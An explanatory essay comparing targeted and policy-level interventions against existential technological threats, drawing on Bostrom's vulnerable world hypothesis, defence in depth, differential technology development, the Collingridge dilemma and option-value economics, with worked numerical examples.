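# Policy-level and targeted interventions against existential technological threats

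## What separates a policy-level intervention from a targeted one?

An existential technological threat is a technology whose use, misuse or escape could kill all of humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence are the usual candidates. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, define an existential catastrophe a little more carefully, as either premature human extinction or some other irreversible outcome about as bad.

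A targeted intervention by a government or treaty body aims at one identified hazard, for instance by destroying a particular stockpile or banning one kind of experiment. A policy-level intervention changes the rules or capacities that govern a whole class of technologies, so it also affects hazards nobody has identified yet. Neither term is settled, and writers on the subject also use "broad", "narrow", "general" and "specific", with varying meanings.

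One example comes from biology. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests background checks and monitoring for staff in certain kinds of laboratory. He also suggests that people should no longer be free to buy their own DNA synthesis machines, which build genetic material to order. Instead, a small number of closely supervised providers would sell synthesis as a service.

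Staff monitoring can catch a hostile employee with access to a dangerous pathogen, but not an outsider who orders the pathogen's genetic sequence and assembles it at home. Supervised synthesis would require that outsider to go through a provider. It would also require this of a customer ordering an agent that isn't on any list, though this only helps if the provider can tell that the order is dangerous.

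The difference is one of degree. Bostrom classes both measures as "more targeted interventions" because he is comparing them with a much broader remedy, intensive surveillance combined with effective global governance. Staff monitoring can also help against unknown threats. Bostrom argues that a newly discovered biological weapon might, for its first few years, be usable only by specialists in one type of lab, in which case screening them would buy time. Staff monitoring is still near the targeted end of the range, because it covers one small group and stops helping once the technique spreads beyond it.

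### Early or late is a separate choice

The timing of an intervention is separate from its breadth. Pre-emptive interventions come before a hazard exists or has hurt anyone, while reactive ones follow harm or an unmistakable warning. Both have drawbacks, known as the Collingridge dilemma, because a technology is easy to change early on, when its harms are unknown, but hard to change by the time they are known.

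An existential catastrophe rules out any later recovery, as Toby Ord notes in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*. A "late" response to an existential threat can therefore only be a response to a smaller disaster or a near miss, made to try to prevent the larger catastrophe.

Crossing the two choices gives four combinations, and history offers something for each.

| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
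| **Targeted** | Calculations, begun in 1942, on whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere | The Montreal Protocol's phase-out of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) |
| **Policy-level** | The Biological Weapons Convention, as it bears on agents nobody has made yet | Nuclear non-proliferation treaties after Hiroshima and Nagasaki |

The atmospheric check is the clearest of the four examples. Edward Teller, a physicist on the American bomb project, realised that the heat of a nuclear explosion might set off a self-sustaining reaction in the air or the sea. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the Los Alamos laboratory, told his superior and ordered further calculations, which indicated that it would not. The physicists were addressing one specific mechanism, and they did so before anyone had built a bomb. The Montreal Protocol was equally specific, covering one family of industrial chemicals,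 but states adopted it after those chemicals had begun destroying the ozone layer.

The examples in the policy-level row fit less neatly. Bostrom credits treaties and anti-proliferation efforts with helping to limit nuclear weapons to nine states. These efforts govern the spread of a whole technology, though a strict reader could call nuclear weapons a single hazard and move the efforts up a row. The Biological Weapons Convention bans a class of weapon, including pathogens that no one has yet designed. But states had developed biological weapons well before they signed it, so the treaty counts as early only for agents that don't exist yet.

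A governing body can combine targeted and policy-level measures in a cycle. It lists the hazards it knows, uses targeted measures to remove or restrict them, searches for others, adds what it finds to the list and starts again. It matters both how many undiscovered hazards already exist and how quickly research adds new ones. A policy-level measure such as a licensing regime can slow the arrival of new hazards, or set in advance who may handle a new discovery until it is listed.

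Bostrom comes close to recommending such a programme when he advises anyone who wants to make civilisation safer to start with partial solutions and "patch up particular domains" where a disastrous invention seems most likely. His suggestions include better tracking of biological materials and equipment, tighter know-your-customer rules for suppliers, and stronger whistleblower systems. He warns that such patches protect against only some scenarios, and perhaps only for a while.

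### The urn of inventions

The warning follows from Bostrom's comparison of technological progress to drawing balls from a giant urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are mixed blessings or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that, invariably or by default, destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity cannot put a ball back once it has drawn it. It has not drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than wise policy.

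Taken literally, this urn makes early targeted action impossible, because nobody can know a ball's colour before drawing it. A society can only change how it draws, or prepare for whatever comes out. Bostrom considers this too simple and adds that the balls might have textures that correlate with their colours, and that elastic bands might connect some of them, so that pulling out one drags others along. How much a targeted approach can achieve in advance depends heavily on how well people can read these textures. Sometimes they can see a danger before anyone perfects the technology. Bostrom would discourage research on using lasers to enrich uranium, for example, because a cheaper process with a smaller industrial footprint would make it easier to produce bomb material.

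The vulnerable world hypothesis is, informally, the claim that the urn contains at least one black ball. Bostrom's exact version is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point gain a set of capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilisation "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition".

That last phrase describes a world much like the present one, with three features:

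1. States have limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot reliably stop an individual or small group from carrying out an illegal act, even one that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose.
2. The world has limited capacity for global governance. No dependable mechanism solves global coordination problems, least of all where states see vital security interests at stake.
3. Motives vary widely. Many actors pursue money, power or convenience, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

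Civilisation could therefore survive even if the hypothesis is true, by leaving the default condition in time. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

Bostrom also sets the bar for "devastation" below extinction. He counts any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50 per cent in world output that lasts over a decade. Fifteen per cent is more than double the combined share of humanity that died in the two world wars and the Spanish flu. A halving of world output would be larger than any fall on record, including the Great Depression's, which is estimated at 15 per cent or less. But billions of people would survive either event and might rebuild. Bostrom sets the bar there because he wants to know when the danger would justify drastic changes in policing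 and government, and he thinks disasters well short of extinction could do so. He mentions a stricter version of the hypothesis, limited to existential catastrophe, but sets it aside. The world could therefore be vulnerable in his main sense without humanity facing extinction.

### Four ways for a world to be vulnerable

Bostrom sorts vulnerabilities by who would cause the devastation and why.

In the Type-1, or "easy nukes", scenario, passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass would be enough to make an atomic bomb. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred by any punishment. In a world of eight billion, that is more than 8,000 people, each able to destroy a city. The harder a weapon is to make, the more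 destructive it has to be to threaten civilisation. Civilisation might well cope if five semi-skilled people had to work for a year to make one small bomb, but probably not if the same effort produced a pathogen that could kill billions, since one success would be enough.

This scenario also shows that a targeted intervention can be harsh. Bostrom imagines that after a few cities had been destroyed, governments might confiscate glass and batteries, raid homes and execute people on the spot for possessing banned materials, all to suppress a single known hazard.

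In **Type-2a ("safe first strike")** cases, powerful actors, usually states, have both the means to devastate civilisation and a reason to use them. By the mid-1960s each Cold War superpower could be fairly sure of striking back after a nuclear attack, largely because missile submarines were hard to find. Bostrom asks what would have happened if submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect. Each side would have expected to come through relatively unscathed if it fired first, and would have known that the other was making the same calculation, so war could have broken out even if neither was suicidal.

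**Type-2b, "worse global warming".** No single actor can do much damage in this case, but a great many have an incentive to do a little. Bostrom imagines a climate several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases, so that the world faces warming of 15 or 20°C instead of the roughly 3°C actually expected. In a simplified version, some private action saves each person who takes it a fraction of their annual income, but civilisation collapses if half the world takes it. He guesses that a saving of less than 1 per cent might be enough to tempt that many people.

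In a **Type-0 ("surprising strangelets")** threat, a technology carries a hidden flaw, and responsible people, acting without malice or rivalry, go ahead because they believe the benefits outweigh the risks. In Bostrom's example, a high-energy physics experiment starts a process that converts ordinary matter into an exotic form called strange matter and destroys the planet. Physicists have analysed this possibility and put the chance at practically zero. Their analysis could still be wrong, as American scientists' calculations were before the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954. They predicted a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, because they assumed that one isotope of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the reaction. It did, and the yield was 15 megatons.

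### Beckstead's broad and targeted approaches

"Targeted" has another well-known use, which draws the distinction differently. The philosopher Nick Beckstead's doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), distinguishes broad from targeted attempts to influence the long-run course of civilisation. Broad approaches, such as better education for talented young people, rely on ripple effects that nobody can foresee in detail. Targeted approaches aim at something more specific, such as stopping an asteroid from hitting the Earth. The two form a spectrum, with teaching children to be good stewards of the future somewhere in the middle.

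By that test, nearly every measure discussed so far is targeted. Supervised DNA synthesis and the Biological Weapons Convention are both meant to reduce the number of biological catastrophes, and even Bostrom's world-spanning surveillance is meant to have a specific effect. Beckstead asks how foreseeable the benefit is, whereas the distinction between targeted and policy-level measures depends on whether the hazard must be known beforehand. His talk from the same year, *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future*, comes closer to this second question. He contrasts work on specific pivotal challenges with building humanity's capacity to handle a wide range of them.

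These terms have confused even people who use them daily. Robert Wiblin's *What is a 'broad intervention' and what is a 'narrow intervention'?* (2015) lists six possible meanings of the contrast, including the number of causal steps between a measure and its effect, the number of separate ways it could work, and the range of future scenarios in which it works at all. The last is closest to "policy-level". Supervised synthesis takes few causal steps (an order arrives, someone checks it, someone refuses it) but could work against many pathogens.

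The choice of meaning matters when people argue from history. *Broad vs. narrow interventions*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, collects several arguments for broad work. Beckstead imagines someone in 1500 who wants future people to have rapid long-distance communication. Drafting telephone designs would have been futile, but becoming a teacher or defending the freedom of science might have helped. According to the entry, Ord replies that most existential risk now comes from technologies developed since about the mid-twentieth century, so people today can name dangers that nobody in 1500 could. He adds that broad work already receives tens of thousands of times more funding than targeted work.

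Both sides are arguing about broad work in Beckstead's sense, and neither argument fully applies to regulating dangerous technology. A person in 1500 could not have designed a telephone or written sensible rules for DNA synthesis, so the example counts against early policy-level measures as well as targeted ones. Ord's funding comparison is also limited, because vast spending on broad work such as education does not mean that anyone has paid to supervise DNA synthesis.

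Beckstead had become less sceptical of targeted changes by the time of his interview in Wiblin (2017), *Nick Beckstead on how to spend billions of dollars preventing human extinction*. Among other things, he wanted more antiviral drugs that work against a broad spectrum of viruses. In his terms this is targeted work, because it aims at pandemics. The drugs might also work against a virus that nobody has discovered or designed yet, which makes them policy-level under the other distinction.

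## What can policy-level measures stop that targeted ones cannot?

Bostrom recommends targeted patches as a place to start, but he also argues that no collection of them can protect civilisation against every kind of black ball. He gets there by elimination. If the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, he sees four ways in which civilisation might still escape devastation:

1. Restrict technological development.
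2. Change people's motives, so that the world no longer contains a large population with the usual human spread of them.
3. Build extremely effective preventive policing, so that a state can stop almost any individual or small group before they commit a gravely illegal act.
4. Build global governance strong enough to make states cooperate even where their vital security interests pull the other way.

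He thinks the first two can help only a little, and that narrower remedies such as secrecy leave large gaps. The remaining options are policing and global governance.

### Halting invention and changing motives

Bostrom uses "technology" broadly, to include scientific ideas and ways of organising people as well as machines, so stopping its development altogether would mean ending inventive activity almost everywhere. He considers that unrealistic, and adds that permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He does favour giving up a few especially dangerous lines of research.

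Changing people's motives may reduce the risk of devastation only slightly. Suppose someone invents a weapon that an ordinary person could use to kill at least a million people, though nobody knows yet how many more. Bostrom treats death tolls of one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion and everyone alive as roughly equally likely. His threshold for devastation is the death of 15 per cent of humanity, about 1.2 billion people, so causing it could take anywhere from one to about 1,200 attackers. That range spans roughly ten doublings. Halving the number of people willing to use the weapon removes one doubling, so it would prevent devastation in about one case in ten. Bostrom guesses that halving this group would cut the risk by 5 or 10 per cent.

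Milder motives would do more good among states, because there are so few of them. The "safe first strike" scenario would be much less frightening if the rival powers felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. Milder motives would do little in the "worse global warming" scenario. If people became twice as altruistic and gave up 2 per cent of their income instead of 1 per cent, that would save civilisation only if the private gain from the harmful action fell between those two figures.

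### Secrecy, materials, deterrence and caution

Bostrom then considers more specific countermeasures, including secrecy. He imagines the physicist Leo Szilard, who conceived the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, discovering the easily made bomb of the "easy nukes" scenario. Szilard would have to persuade his colleagues to stop publishing. Few would listen unless he explained why, and explaining would spread the secret. In reality, Szilard persuaded some physicists to withhold results on fission, while others refused. Even if the secret were kept perfectly, someone else could make the same discovery. Bostrom calls censorship a stopgap at best, though he admits that successful suppression might leave no trace in the public record, so the known cases may make censorship look less effective than it is.

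Controlling materials has a better record, at least for nuclear weapons, but it would fail against a weapon made from materials that are already widely available. Sandberg's review of past bans, in *Differential Technology Development*, similarly suggests that bans can work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one authority both makes and enforces the decision. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in places that are hard to monitor. In the 1990s the United States tried to limit the spread of strong encryption through export controls, but largely failed because code is so easy to copy.

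Sandberg also describes a 1995 protocol that prohibited lasers designed to blind people before any army had used them in battle. The ban seems to have held. States have largely supported it, although some have built weapons that dazzle people or blind equipment, which may get around part of it. Interest in blinding lasers appears to be low, so the protocol is weak evidence that a ban would hold for a weapon many people badly wanted. Sandberg concludes that no ban he looked at was completely effective. An imperfect ban is still useful for most technologies, but a single violation could be catastrophic if it involves a pathogen that needs only one release.

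Deterrence fails for a similar reason. A few people would attack no matter what the punishment was, and with a sufficiently destructive weapon, even a handful of them could cause a catastrophe.

Caution can help prevent accidents if the first group to reach a dangerous technology holds back and less careful groups don't go ahead anyway. It does almost nothing to stop a determined attacker. Studying a risk also doesn't reduce it unless someone acts on the findings.

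Together, these measures could still stop many attacks and accidents. Bostrom objects that they all depend on facts about the invention that nobody can choose, such as whether its ingredients are rare or its discovery is easy to repeat.

### Policing everyone and governing states

Surveillance depends less on such facts, because it watches people instead of ingredients. Bostrom illustrates it with a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones that send encrypted video and sound to a central system. Software classifies what the wearer is doing and passes anything suspicious to a human officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. People may take the tag off only where other sensors are watching. (Bostrom says he chose the Orwellian name on purpose.)

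Bostrom calculates that if monitoring cost around 140 dollars per person per year, covering the entire world population would take less than 1 per cent of world output. For eight billion people, the total would be about 1.1 trillion dollars a year. He does not forecast that particular price, but he expects cheaper cameras, storage and computing to make such a system affordable soon. He also thinks that at 140 dollars per person the system might pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime.

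Domestic surveillance does little to stop a government that wants to strike first. Bostrom notes that stronger social control may have made past wars worse by helping states to tax, conscript and spread propaganda. For this threat he considers global governance. A sufficiently powerful world institution could order states to dismantle their nuclear weapons and send in inspectors, or keep its own arsenal in case a state cheated. It could also deal with a state that refused to police its own citizens. A country without effective controls would endanger all the others if one person with a pathogen could kill billions.

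The table sets the two capacities against Bostrom's four types of vulnerability.

| Vulnerability | Preventive policing | Global governance |
|---|---|---|
| Type-1, "easy nukes" | Stops attackers before they act | Compels states that refuse to police |
| Type-2a, "safe first strike" | Helps little and may do harm | Bans the weapon and inspects for it |
| Type-2b, "worse global warming" | Usually unnecessary, as states can punish polluters later | Stops states free-riding on others |
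| Type-0, "surprising strangelets" | No direct help | No direct help |

The gap in the last row is real, because a world government could overlook a technology's hidden flaw as easily as a laboratory could. Bostrom therefore claims only that the two capacities together would stabilise "most" vulnerabilities. He also notes that leaders with great powers of surveillance might be either more or less prone to foolish decisions.

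He also limits what the capacities have to cover. Policing would have to suppress only acts that a very large majority strongly opposes. Global governance would have to solve only the gravest disputes between states, and would not need to cover trade or taxation. His argument also doesn't require the world institution to be legitimate. A single superpower able to impose its will in an emergency would be enough for the hypothesis.

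### Despotism and the single point of failure

Bostrom himself lists several objections to surveillance and world government. Better tools of social control could help a despot put down a rebellion. An intolerant majority could impose its views on everyone, because people with unpopular beliefs would have nowhere to hide. Even without persecution, people who know they are always being recorded might become duller and more guarded. And if a bad ideology or a special interest captured a world government, no independent country would be left to show that there was a better way.

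Bostrom says little about most of these dangers because he considers them already well known, and he does not judge whether the benefits outweigh them. To reduce the risk of despotism, he suggests dividing control of the system so that several independent bodies must approve its use and each official sees only the information they need. Governments could also build the system early but leave it mostly switched off, since he worries that waiting for a visible threat may be too late. He concedes that an idle system would still carry some of the risk, because a later government could turn it on.

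Bostrom's last reply is that if a frightened government is likely to build mass surveillance in a hurry after a disaster, a careful project begun in calmer times might lower the risk of tyranny because it would already be in place. That could be right, but it depends on the project staying careful for decades. Bostrom acknowledges that a well-intentioned system might have hidden flaws, or might be copied elsewhere without the same democratic safeguards.

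### Tabarrok's antidotes

In *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, Maxwell Tabarrok (2022) argues that a global surveillance state would probably increase existential risk, so even someone who cares only about that risk has reason to oppose it. He thinks fast and open technological progress would protect us better.

His case for progress is that dangerous inventions have antidotes. Cheap vaccines, better protective equipment or stronger immune systems could defeat a bioterrorist without anyone monitoring laboratories. If every black ball has at least one antidote in the urn, drawing many balls at once raises the chance of drawing a black ball and its antidote together. If the antidote comes out later, drawing faster shortens the wait for it.

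The first effect is small. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls in random order, including one black ball and its only antidote. If we draw one ball at a time, the chance of drawing the black ball before its antidote is 50 per cent. If we draw ten at a time, the two balls share a batch one time in eleven, which lowers that chance to about 45 per cent. More antidotes would improve the odds, as would an ability to recognise which balls to draw.

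A reader who replied to the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum raised a more serious problem, that a technology can be discovered without being deployed. A pathogen might need only one release, whereas a vaccine has to reach nearly everyone. The same reader asked whether people would really feel safe if humanity discovered every possible technology tomorrow. Tabarrok answered that it depends on relative cost. An engineered virus that costs five dollars per infection might call for vaccines at a dollar a dose or masks at 50 cents each, and he would count something as an antidote only if it were that cheap and powerful. This definition rescues the argument but makes it much harder to believe that every black ball has an antidote.

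Tabarrok is more persuasive about governments. A state can have the power to prevent a catastrophe and still not use it. He points out that economists have known for centuries that farm subsidies are wasteful, yet almost every country pays them because they benefit a small, politically active group. A world state would have the same weakness, and it would also need to hold on to power to do its job. He thinks at least 15 per cent of the population might strongly resent such a state, and that suppressing them could itself become a catastrophe on the scale Bostrom fears.

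Several readers objected that Tabarrok had misdescribed Bostrom's position. Bostrom analyses mass surveillance and offers what he calls a pro tanto reason for it, one that other considerations could outweigh. One reader added that the example of a pandemic weapon already assumes that masks and vaccines have failed, since otherwise the weapon wouldn't be a black ball. Tabarrok admitted that some of his wording was loose, but he pointed to the summary where Bostrom says civilisation would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance" to have a general defence against such inventions. He also complained that the need for surveillance follows trivially if the definition of a black ball rules out every other remedy.

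The readers are right about the text, since Bostrom declines to give an overall recommendation. But his account leaves more room for antidotes than that last objection suggests. He describes a vulnerability as opening when someone discovers the dangerous technique and closing once protection becomes affordable, so surveillance might be necessary only in the interval. One reader suggested strong but temporary controls. Tabarrok replied that this works only if people have a reliable way of taking the powers back afterwards, which neither Bostrom nor his defenders supply.

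### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

Many options fall between fixing individual hazards and monitoring everyone. One is differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up the ones that protect against them. Sandberg describes it as using the ways technologies reduce one another's risks "by affecting their relative timing".

Even if humanity is bound to develop every important technology eventually, the order can still matter, so a policy can help without preventing an invention forever. Sandberg points out that long sea voyages didn't have to come before vaccines. Had vaccines come first, they could have prevented the massive pandemics that followed Europeans to the Americas. If people had developed space rockets before nuclear weapons, some might have been living on other planets by the time a nuclear war became possible.

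Helpful technologies can be grouped into three kinds. Safety technologies make another technology less harmful, as when carbon capture reduces a power station's emissions. Defensive technologies protect people from harmful uses of a technology, and substitutes remove the need for the risky technology. Bostrom's examples include disease monitoring and air filtration. Both work as policy-level measures because they don't require anyone to know which pathogen is coming, and they don't require people to wear surveillance cameras.

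Speeding up protection also avoids some of the problems with bans. According to Sandberg, bans restrict open research and business more than the technology itself, because researchers and companies generally obey the law and criminals do not. A clumsy ban could therefore stop work on defences without stopping the people those defences are meant to guard against.

The two kinds of technology are hard to tell apart. The mathematician John von Neumann argued in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques are too closely related for anyone to separate them for long, and he thought military secrecy had kept them apart for perhaps five years at most. Tabarrok's modern example is research on cheaper ways to manufacture vaccines, which also makes pathogens easier to produce. Both points weaken the case for detailed long-term planning. They are weaker objections to obvious choices such as funding air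 filters and not developing bioweapons, and even a few years' delay could be worthwhile if a defence is nearly ready. But where attack keeps a lasting advantage over defence, Bostrom accepts that changing the order in which technologies are developed only delays the danger.

### Three layers of defence

Air filters prevent nobody from making a pathogen. They help afterwards, when it is spreading. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), organise their whole approach around such differences in timing. They describe three layers of defence:

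- Prevention lowers the chance that a catastrophe starts at all.
- Response lowers the chance that it grows into a global catastrophe.
- Resilience lowers the chance that a global catastrophe kills everyone or prevents recovery.

Extinction happens only if prevention, response and resilience all fail, so its probability is the product of the chances that each layer fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. Suppose that over some period prevention has a 0.1 chance of failing, response 0.2 and resilience 0.05. Then the risk of extinction is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.001. Halving any one of the three numbers halves the risk, so extra money is best spent on whichever is cheapest to halve. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that a society should usually divide its budget among all three layers.

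This gives a second answer to Bostrom's problem of the unknown black ball. Prevention often requires some idea of what to prevent, but a stock of food or an isolated settlement can help after many disasters, including ones that nobody predicted. Response is in between, because doctors can organise hospitals in advance but can't develop a vaccine against a virus they have never seen. The later layers have a limit in Bostrom's terms, since good resilience could save the species without preventing devastation.

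Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if each one is estimated given that the earlier layers have failed. A planner who estimates the layers separately can badly understate the danger. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a severe international crisis, during which the three layers fail with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.4. In calmer times they fail with probabilities of about 0.056, 0.133 and 0.011. The average failure probabilities are still 0.1, 0.2 and 0.05, as before. But the crisis alone contributes 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.016 to the risk of extinction, and calm times add almost nothing, so the total risk is about sixteen times the original estimate.

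In that example the best policy would be to make the crisis less likely. Halving its chance would nearly halve the total risk, whatever the hazard. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the term "risk factors" for conditions, such as bad global governance, that weaken the defences without directly threatening extinction. Better international institutions could therefore reduce the risk even without the powers Bostrom describes.

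### Ord on neglected work

None of this settles how to divide money between broad and targeted measures. Ord's point that broad work already gets far more funding concerns where the next dollar should go. If every doubling of a field's budget does about the same amount of good, an extra million dollars does far more good in a small field than in a large one. If broad work gets 10,000 times as much funding as targeted work, doubling the broad budget would have to do 10,000 times as much good as doubling the targeted one for the next dollar to do as much good in either field.

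Air filtration research and emergency food planning address many hazards, but their budgets are far smaller than education's, so someone persuaded by Ord could fund them without contradiction.

### The price of slowing all science

A pause in all science would be among the most general measures possible, because it wouldn't require knowing which discoveries were dangerous. It would also mean giving up large benefits. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) weighs the estimated benefits to society of faster science against the danger that science will soon allow many more people to engineer deadly viruses. He asks whether to speed science up, but the same tradeoff applies in reverse to a modest slowdown, which would give up some of those benefits to reduce the danger.

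In his preferred model, a dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone earning $50,000 a year, mostly by raising incomes and improving health later on. Slowing science would give up some of that benefit but delay the more dangerous period.

Clancy takes the risk estimates from a forecasting tournament in which 170 people debated threats to humanity. Half were specialists and half were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The median superforecaster gave a 4 per cent chance that, by 2100, an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1 per cent of humanity within a five-year period. The median specialist gave about 10 per cent.

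Those estimates favour faster science if extinction is excluded. In Clancy's model, new biological dangers would have to kill an extra 0.15 per cent of the population every year, about 12 million people in a world of eight billion, before they outweighed the benefits. He considers the best forecasts to be well below that. The result holds under several changes of assumption, including an earlier start to the dangerous period.

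Once extinction is included, whether accelerating science is worthwhile depends on whose forecasts one accepts. Specialists and superforecasters differed by a factor of two or three on a large engineered pandemic, but Clancy calculates that the specialists' forecasts imply an annual extinction risk 140 times as high. On the specialists' figures, in one version of the model, it would be wrong to accelerate science if the long-run future is worth more than 100 years of present-day welfare. Many people concerned about extinction would value it at far more than that. On the superforecasters' figures, the threshold would be much higher. It would be about 14,000 years if it rose in proportion to the difference in risk, though the full model includes other factors.

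The effect of a delay also depends on what happens during it. Clancy considers the possibility that AI, developing largely outside academic science, produces a defence against engineered viruses. In that case, holding back biology for a few years might prevent the danger altogether. But if the defences have to come from biology, a pause would delay them too. He also discusses a 2020 growth model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which a larger economy brings more danger each year but a richer society eventually spends heavily on safety. Faster growth can reduce the total risk in this model by shortening the dangerous period.

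Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, and so towards the view that science is worth its risks, but he accepts that the evidence on the most important numbers is thin. His figures cover only biological dangers, so proposals to slow all frontier AI would need a separate calculation. He leaves out the risks of advanced AI partly because a few large companies drive that research.

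## When is it better to act early than to wait and learn?

A delay in approving any technology, like Clancy's pause in biology, is only as useful as what people learn or build during it. A year of waiting is mostly wasted unless the government learns something new, such as whether the technology is dangerous.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 manufacturers could easily have changed its design, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Decades later everyone could see the damage, but by then changing the car meant changing many other things that depended on it.

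### Keeping technologies correctable

Collingridge expected people to keep making mistakes about new technologies even with better forecasting, so he looked for decisions that would be easy to correct. He called a decision highly "corrigible" if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake does only small damage that they can soon repair.

*Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, reports Collingridge's advice that a society should keep several technical options available so that it doesn't depend on any one of them. If it can't tell what correcting a mistake would cost, it should prefer options with low fixed costs, because it loses less by abandoning them. For example, many small power stations are easier to correct than a few enormous ones. Collingridge's cautionary cases included nuclear power, prefabricated tower blocks, large irrigation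 schemes and the American space shuttle. All took a long time to build and needed a lot of capital and specialised infrastructure. They might be economical once running, but mistakes were slow and expensive to fix.

He also noticed that a large technology can distort the evidence about itself. Energy planners forecast high growth in demand and build for it, then consumers use more because supply is plentiful. The forecast seems to have been correct, but partly because the building programme increased demand.

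Croy's main objection is that correctability costs money, and nobody can know early on how much to spend on it. If people in 1908 could not foresee air pollution from cars, they could not have estimated the cost of monitoring it either. A developer can't spend the whole budget on detecting errors that might turn out to be trivial. Croy would therefore include some correctable options among those under development, without requiring every technology to be correctable. He also thinks Collingridge overstated our ignorance. The electric car was new in some ways in 1990, but people could predict its effects far better than people in 1908 could predict those of the car.

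Croy's objection is weaker for existential threats, because the possible mistakes are not trivial. But Collingridge's remedy is also limited here, since trial and error only works if people survive the errors. A government therefore has to arrange for mistakes to show up while they are still small, and whether it can do that depends on the technology.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists reached a similar idea by asking when to develop wilderness if the development is permanent and nobody yet knows what the untouched land is worth. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher asked this in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), as did Claude Henry in the same year. Fisher later restated the model in its simplest form in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997).

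There are two periods. Let B₁(0) be the benefit in the first period without development and B₁(1) the benefit with it. B₂(0) and B₂(1) are the same for the second period, but their values are uncertain until that period begins. A planner who develops now has to live with the result:

Value of developing now = B₁(1) + E[B₂(1)]

Here E means the expected value, the average over the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. A planner who holds off can see how things turn out and then pick the better course:

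Value of holding off = B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0), B₂(1)}]

Many cost-benefit studies (including, Fisher admits, some of his own) ignored the learning. They replaced the uncertain benefits with their averages and chose between those, which gives B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0)], E[B₂(1)]}. The difference between the two values of holding off is the option value:

Option value = E[max{B₂(0), B₂(1)}] − max{E[B₂(0)], E[B₂(1)]}

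The value of being able to wait and learn can never be negative, because someone who chooses after learning the facts can still make the choice they would have made beforehand. It doesn't depend on the planner disliking risk. Fisher shows that it is mathematically the same as the value that investors place on being able to postpone building a factory. In both cases, delay is valuable only because the decision-maker will learn something and can still act on it.

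Arrow and Fisher concluded that an efficient policy will generally restrict an irreversible activity to some extent. This supports acting early, although people often use "wait and learn" to mean letting the activity proceed. A regulator who waits while companies deploy a technology has allowed the irreversible step. To keep the choice open, the regulator has to restrict deployment now and make the final decision later.

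Restrictions can have permanent costs too. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* discusses climate policy as a case where both acting and waiting can be irreversible. Governments may be unable to recover money spent on cutting emissions, but they may also be unable to undo warming that happens while they wait. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the case for holding back under uncertainty applies more widely than economists had recognised, but fails if people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods.

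### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A technology has a 0.1 chance of being dangerous, in which case deploying it causes a single loss of 1,000. Otherwise it yields 50 in each of two periods. Future gains count as much as present ones.

| Choice | Result if safe (0.9) | Result if dangerous (0.1) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 100 | −1,000 | −10 |
| Never deploy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
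| Wait, learn nothing, then deploy | 50 | −1,000 | −55 |
| Wait, learn the truth, then decide | 50 | 0 | 45 |

A government that had to make a final decision today would refuse, since refusing is worth 0 and going ahead is worth −10. If it can wait one period and learn the truth, its position is worth 45, all of which is option value.

Perfect learning is too much to hope for. Suppose that waiting exposes a dangerous technology only a fraction *d* of the time and never raises a false alarm. If no danger shows and the government deploys, the expected value is

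0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × (1 − *d*) × 1,000 = 100*d* − 55

which is positive only if *d* is above 0.55. At exactly 0.55, a period without bad news lowers the probability of danger from 10 per cent to just under 5 per cent, and at that probability the possible gain of 50 and the possible loss of 1,000 balance. Below 0.55, the government should still refuse after a reassuring wait.

The required *d* rises quickly with the size of the loss. If the loss were 100,000, the required *d* would be 0.9955. A government facing a loss like extinction would need to be nearly certain that the waiting period would have exposed the danger. Otherwise it should keep refusing or find a better way to learn.

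Waiting can be a mistake when the possible loss is smaller. With a loss of 500, deploying at once is worth 40 and waiting for perfect information is worth 45. The gain from waiting is only 5, and it disappears if *d* falls to 0.9. False alarms also make waiting less valuable. If a fifth of safe technologies wrongly look dangerous, waiting is worth 36 instead of 45, even if it reveals every real danger. That figure excludes the measured costs of false alarms and delay discussed later.

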